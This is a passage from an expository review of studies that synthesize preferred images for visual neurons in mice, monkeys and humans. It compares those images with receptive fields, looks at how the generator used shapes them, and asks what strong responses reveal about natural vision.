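The repeated photographs showed how much the neurons' responses varied when the image stayed the same. The network reached about 78% of the accuracy that this variability allowed. It also predicted responses to the synthesized images fairly well: its predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the actual responses. Each neuron tended to respond most to the image synthesized for it, so the images did not excite all neurons equally.

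### The synthesized image against the receptive field

Physiologists call a neuron's template its linear receptive field. Walker and Sinz estimated it by removing the nonlinear steps from the network's shared layers and retraining it, which leaves a linear-nonlinear model. If a neuron has one template, no other image of equal contrast can excite it more than that template does, so showing the neuron both the template and the synthesized image tests whether one template is enough to describe it.

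The table shows how many neurons responded more strongly to the synthesized image than to each alternative. The last two columns count the neurons with a statistically significant difference. A Gabor patch is a set of stripes with faded edges, the standard description of what V1 neurons prefer. For each neuron, the model chose the best Gabor patch from a fine grid of options and the best photograph from 5,000 new ones.

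| Alternative image | Neurons | Synthesized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The synthesized image evoked a stronger response than the receptive field did in 76% of neurons, although the difference was clear in only 30% of them individually. All the comparisons except the first come from a single mouse.

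The synthesized images also looked different from the receptive fields. They contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. The receptive fields were often slightly smaller and lacked this fine detail, and some looked like ordinary Gabor patches. The image prior can't easily explain the difference, because Walker and Sinz used the same synthesis procedure for both models.

The synthesized image might have driven the neurons more strongly than the receptive field because it was a more accurate estimate of the template. Walker and Sinz tested this by using each image as a linear filter to predict responses to 100 photographs, and the receptive field predicted them better. They also fitted a linear-nonlinear model to the convolutional network's own responses, and the resulting receptive fields were virtually identical to those from the real neurons. The same observer can therefore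 have a plain receptive field and an intricate preferred image.

The earlier unit that outputs the larger of two pixels behaves the same way. At equal magnitude, its best image, (1, 0), produces a 41% larger response than its receptive field, (0.71, 0.71). But when we use each image as a filter to predict the unit's responses to white noise, the receptive field's predictions correlate at 0.86 with the real responses, and the best image's at 0.61. These figures come from direct calculation. A preferred image can drive a unit strongly through a nonlinearity that a good linear summary has to average over.

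Two details of the experiment limit what the comparison shows. Walker and Sinz picked the neurons for which the convolutional network most outperformed the linear-nonlinear model, so its advantage over the receptive field is probably smaller in a typical neuron. They also estimated the receptive fields by fitting them to photographs instead of by averaging noise. This helps a receptive field predict responses to other photographs. One measured with white noise might look different and predict those responses less well.

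A pure energy model of a complex cell has a blank receptive field, so Walker and Sinz are not quite right to argue that the receptive field and the preferred image should be identical even in this model. The comparison with Gabor patches tests the model better, because its preferred image is a Gabor patch.

### Stronger responses from a less accurate model

Also in 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo tried to control neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they began with a network trained to recognize objects in more than a million images. They matched its units to the recorded neurons, 5 to 40 neurons at a time, and synthesized images to push chosen neurons beyond their usual range. On average, the neurons responded about 40% more strongly to these images than to natural images like those used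 to fit the model.

They also tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbors quiet. This is harder, because a bold image may excite every neuron in the area. For most of the neurons they tested, they could raise the target's activity with little increase in its neighbors' activity.

The model was much worse at predicting how strong the responses would be. It was nearly 90% accurate for "natural" images, which were computer-rendered objects placed on unrelated photographs, and about 54% accurate for synthesized ones. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) reanalyzed the recordings from three monkeys, looking at individual neurons. With a model based on ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual responses exceeded 0.6 for 85% of neurons on natural images but for only 38% on synthesized ones. Another 40% of neurons had correlations below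 0.4 on the synthesized images.

The 40% increase is compatible with the poor predictions. The optimizer can find images that excite a neuron more than usual if the model is roughly right about which changes increase the response. But because it selects for the highest predicted response, it favors images whose effect the model overestimates, so we should expect real responses to fall somewhat short of the predictions.

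Newer models may narrow the gap. Ren and Bashivan compared 38 networks and found that those trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image often predicted responses to synthesized images much better. A network's accuracy at recognizing objects in unusual images did not indicate how well it would predict these responses. Cowley (2023) trained a model directly on V4 responses, compressed it to a five-thousandth of its size, and then recorded V4 responses to two kinds of images made with the compact models: images meant to maximize a neuron's response, and adversarial images meant to expose surprising sensitivities. The real neurons' preferences matched those of the models. The adversarial images are valuable because a model could produce an image that strongly drives a neuron and still be wrong about which small changes matter.

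### Searching with the neuron's own responses

Preferred images can be synthesized without a fitted model of the neuron. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) had a computer breed images based on a neuron's live firing rate. They recorded from six monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to faces, bodies or places.

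Each image came from a generator network controlled by a list of 4,096 numbers. The first generation contained 40 images based on random grey textures. The monkey saw each one for a tenth of a second while the computer counted spikes. The computer then kept the ten best lists and made 30 new ones by mixing the more successful lists and changing them at random. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

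The firing rate rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. Over the same sessions, responses to a fixed set of reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons hadn't just become more excitable. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. The exception was a site that responded slightly more to photographs of a familiar animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown. The evolved image for that site somewhat resembled the worker.

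At four recording sites in V1, where neurons' preferences are better understood, the stripes in the evolved images broadly matched the orientations that the neurons preferred in a separate test (an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data). Ponce and colleagues also report that evolved images could excite neurons more than images optimized on a fitted network. However, each search optimizes images for only one site, or for the average of a group, whereas Walker and Sinz could synthesize images for 150 neurons overnight.

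### Evolution as repeated reverse correlation

Breeding images is closely related to reverse correlation. Suppose each generation adds white Gaussian noise n to a current list of numbers μ, keeps the variants with the highest responses, and averages them to get the next list. Then

μ_new = μ + E[n | kept]

The last term is the average noise on the trials that the computer kept, like the average noise on "yes" trials in a classification image. By Stein's lemma, it points along the average slope of the probability of being kept. Each generation is therefore a small reverse correlation experiment whose result becomes the base image for the next. This link is an inference from the formulas, and it fits methods that average the best variants better than it fits the 2019 algorithm, which kept its ten best lists unchanged.

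In ordinary reverse correlation the base image is fixed, but in the adaptive version the experimenter keeps changing it to increase the neuron's response until the average slope is close to zero. The noise then no longer reveals which changes would increase the response further, and the experimenter keeps the image itself as the result.

The adaptive version can reach images that excite the neuron strongly, while a fixed set of noise images may never do so. It doesn't save many trials, since 250 generations of 40 images make 10,000 presentations, compared with about 6,400 trials for a rough template of 4,096 values for a linear observer. Ponce and colleagues say that spike-triggered averaging has failed in higher areas because it can't capture nonlinearities. But it measures an average slope even for nonlinear neurons, so it more likely fails because noise hardly excites a neuron that responds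 to faces, or because slopes in different directions cancel.

### The generator still shapes the picture

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) showed that guiding a search with a neuron's own responses doesn't remove the image prior. Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once on the same recording site, one with the earlier generator, which makes texture-like pictures, and the other with BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of whole objects. They counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate.

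| Area | Successful with textures | Successful with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A search may therefore fail because of the generator's limits. Pictures of objects contain many edges, but BigGAN apparently offers no easy way to adjust the edge a V1 neuron responds to without changing the rest of the object.

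In posterior IT, when both searches worked, the final responses were nearly the same, but the images looked very different. For one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird on grass. The bird's neck had a similar curve. Someone who saw only the bird could easily conclude that the site detects birds.

Wang and Ponce conclude that the neurons respond to small local features that both pictures share, but their measurements support this only modestly. They made maps estimating which parts of each picture mattered. The two maps for the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with about 0 for maps from different sites. The overall similarity of the two pictures, measured with a separate network, was 0.41 for the same site and 0.40 for different sites. These differences are statistically reliable but small, so some sites may respond to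 features that have little in common.

### Many preferred images for one neuron

Walker and Sinz found that different random starts led to nearly the same image, and took this as a sign that their neurons had few obvious invariances. Seven years later, a team that included some of the same researchers synthesized 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible while each kept at least 85% of the maximum predicted response (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*).

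They then showed the images to 500 neurons in eight mice, mostly neurons whose images were especially diverse. The average response was 75% of the response to the single best image, not far below the model's prediction. Many of these neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field but responded well to different pieces of the same texture in the other part. Random restarts had missed this because the optimizer always converges on the best image, so it doesn't reveal the continuous range of images that are nearly as good.

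Penalizing similarity between images can produce different images even for a linear unit, so this finding needed a control. Ding and colleagues altered the best image in random directions, keeping each altered image closer to it than any of the 20 varied images were. If a neuron had a single template and all the images had the same contrast, the altered images would excite it at least as much as the varied ones. They produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and natural image patches equally close to the best image produced 63%. This is strong evidence that the variety reflects the neurons' own selectivity and not just the penalty.

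### Images for regions of the human brain

Researchers can't usually record single neurons in healthy people, but functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) fitted a model of these responses to scans of people watching film clips, using activations from many layers of Inception V3. They synthesized images with methods like those of Olah and colleagues.

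They scanned two people again to test images made for five whole regions. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person, including those associated with faces and bodies, and only in the face region for the other. Images based on the average of four people also worked in four new people, with significant differences in three regions. Comparing against images for other regions shows that the images were selective, but not that they excited a region more than a good photograph would.

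Shinkle and Lescroart also made images for single voxels. Some of the images suggested a previously unknown patch of cortex that responds to bodies. They didn't show these images to anyone in a scanner, and they say the finding needs an experimental test.

An earlier study, *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023), tested natural photographs as well as synthesized images. The photographs were the 40 with the highest predicted response for a brain region, out of a collection of 72,000. The study reported that the measured brain activity aligned well with the intended activity.

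### Describing monkey neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, described each neuron's preference in a sentence instead of an image. They used digital twins, networks fitted to recordings from 438 neurons in monkey V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, the twin picked from 1.2 million photographs the 15 with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. A language model described the photographs and summarized what each set had in common. An image generator then drew new pictures from these summaries, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

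Pictures of features that should excite a neuron raised the responses of 96.1% of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Pictures of features that should suppress a neuron lowered the responses of 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random photographs reached the upper threshold for only about 10% of neurons. In V1, the descriptions of exciting features worked about as well, but the descriptions of suppressing features worked for only 56% of neurons.

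These tests used the twin's predictions, not new recordings. They show that a short description can capture much of what drives the twin's most extreme responses. If the twin is wrong about a neuron, the photographs selected with it will be misleading, and a misleading description based on them will still pass the test. The risk is probably smaller than with images from unrestricted optimization, since the generated pictures look more like the natural images used to train the twin. Showing some of the generated pictures to the monkeys would reveal whether the neurons respond as predicted. Lad and colleagues also adjusted the position, size and orientation of each picture to suit the neuron, so the words alone don't account for the whole effect.

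### What a strong response says about ordinary scenes

Most ordinary images drive a neuron much less strongly than its preferred image does. In the mouse experiment, the model predicted that 1.6% of 5,000 photographs would produce more than half of the response to the synthesized image, and 0.04% more than three-quarters. Ding and colleagues searched 41 million patches of natural images and found that about one in 17,000 reached 85% of the maximum response. An accurate preferred image therefore shows what produces a response that the neuron seldom reaches in everyday vision.

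Ren and Bashivan tested more directly whether responses to synthesized images can predict responses to natural ones. They fitted a model to the V4 responses to synthesized images alone. It predicted responses to other synthesized images better than the original model had, but was almost useless for natural images. This shows that even a large set of synthesized images that strongly drive the neurons, with the measured responses to them, may be too narrow a basis for predicting responses to other kinds of images. It doesn't prove that the neurons follow separate rules for synthesized and natural images, because the two sets differ in many ways.

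Ponce and colleagues had more success with an easier test. They used a network to find natural images that were very similar, moderately similar or very dissimilar to an evolved image, and showed them to the same neurons. Firing rates fell with each step down in similarity, typically by about 6 to 21 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. So the evolved image did carry information about how the neurons would respond to new photographs. But the groups were far apart in a large collection, so the earlier caution about extreme pairs of photographs also applies here.

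A preferred image also doesn't show what lowers a neuron's response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) found that the images that suppress some V4 neurons are as coherent as the images that excite them, with particular contours, colors or textures. Two such neurons could share a preferred image and still respond differently to a scene that contains one neuron's suppressing pattern.

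Even the small changes to an image that raise a neuron's response can depend on the image. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (2022) estimated spike-triggered averages around individual natural images, which give the small change that most effectively raises a cell's response to each image. For some cells in the retina, well before the cortex, that change varied systematically from image to image, and no small set of averages could describe the cell.
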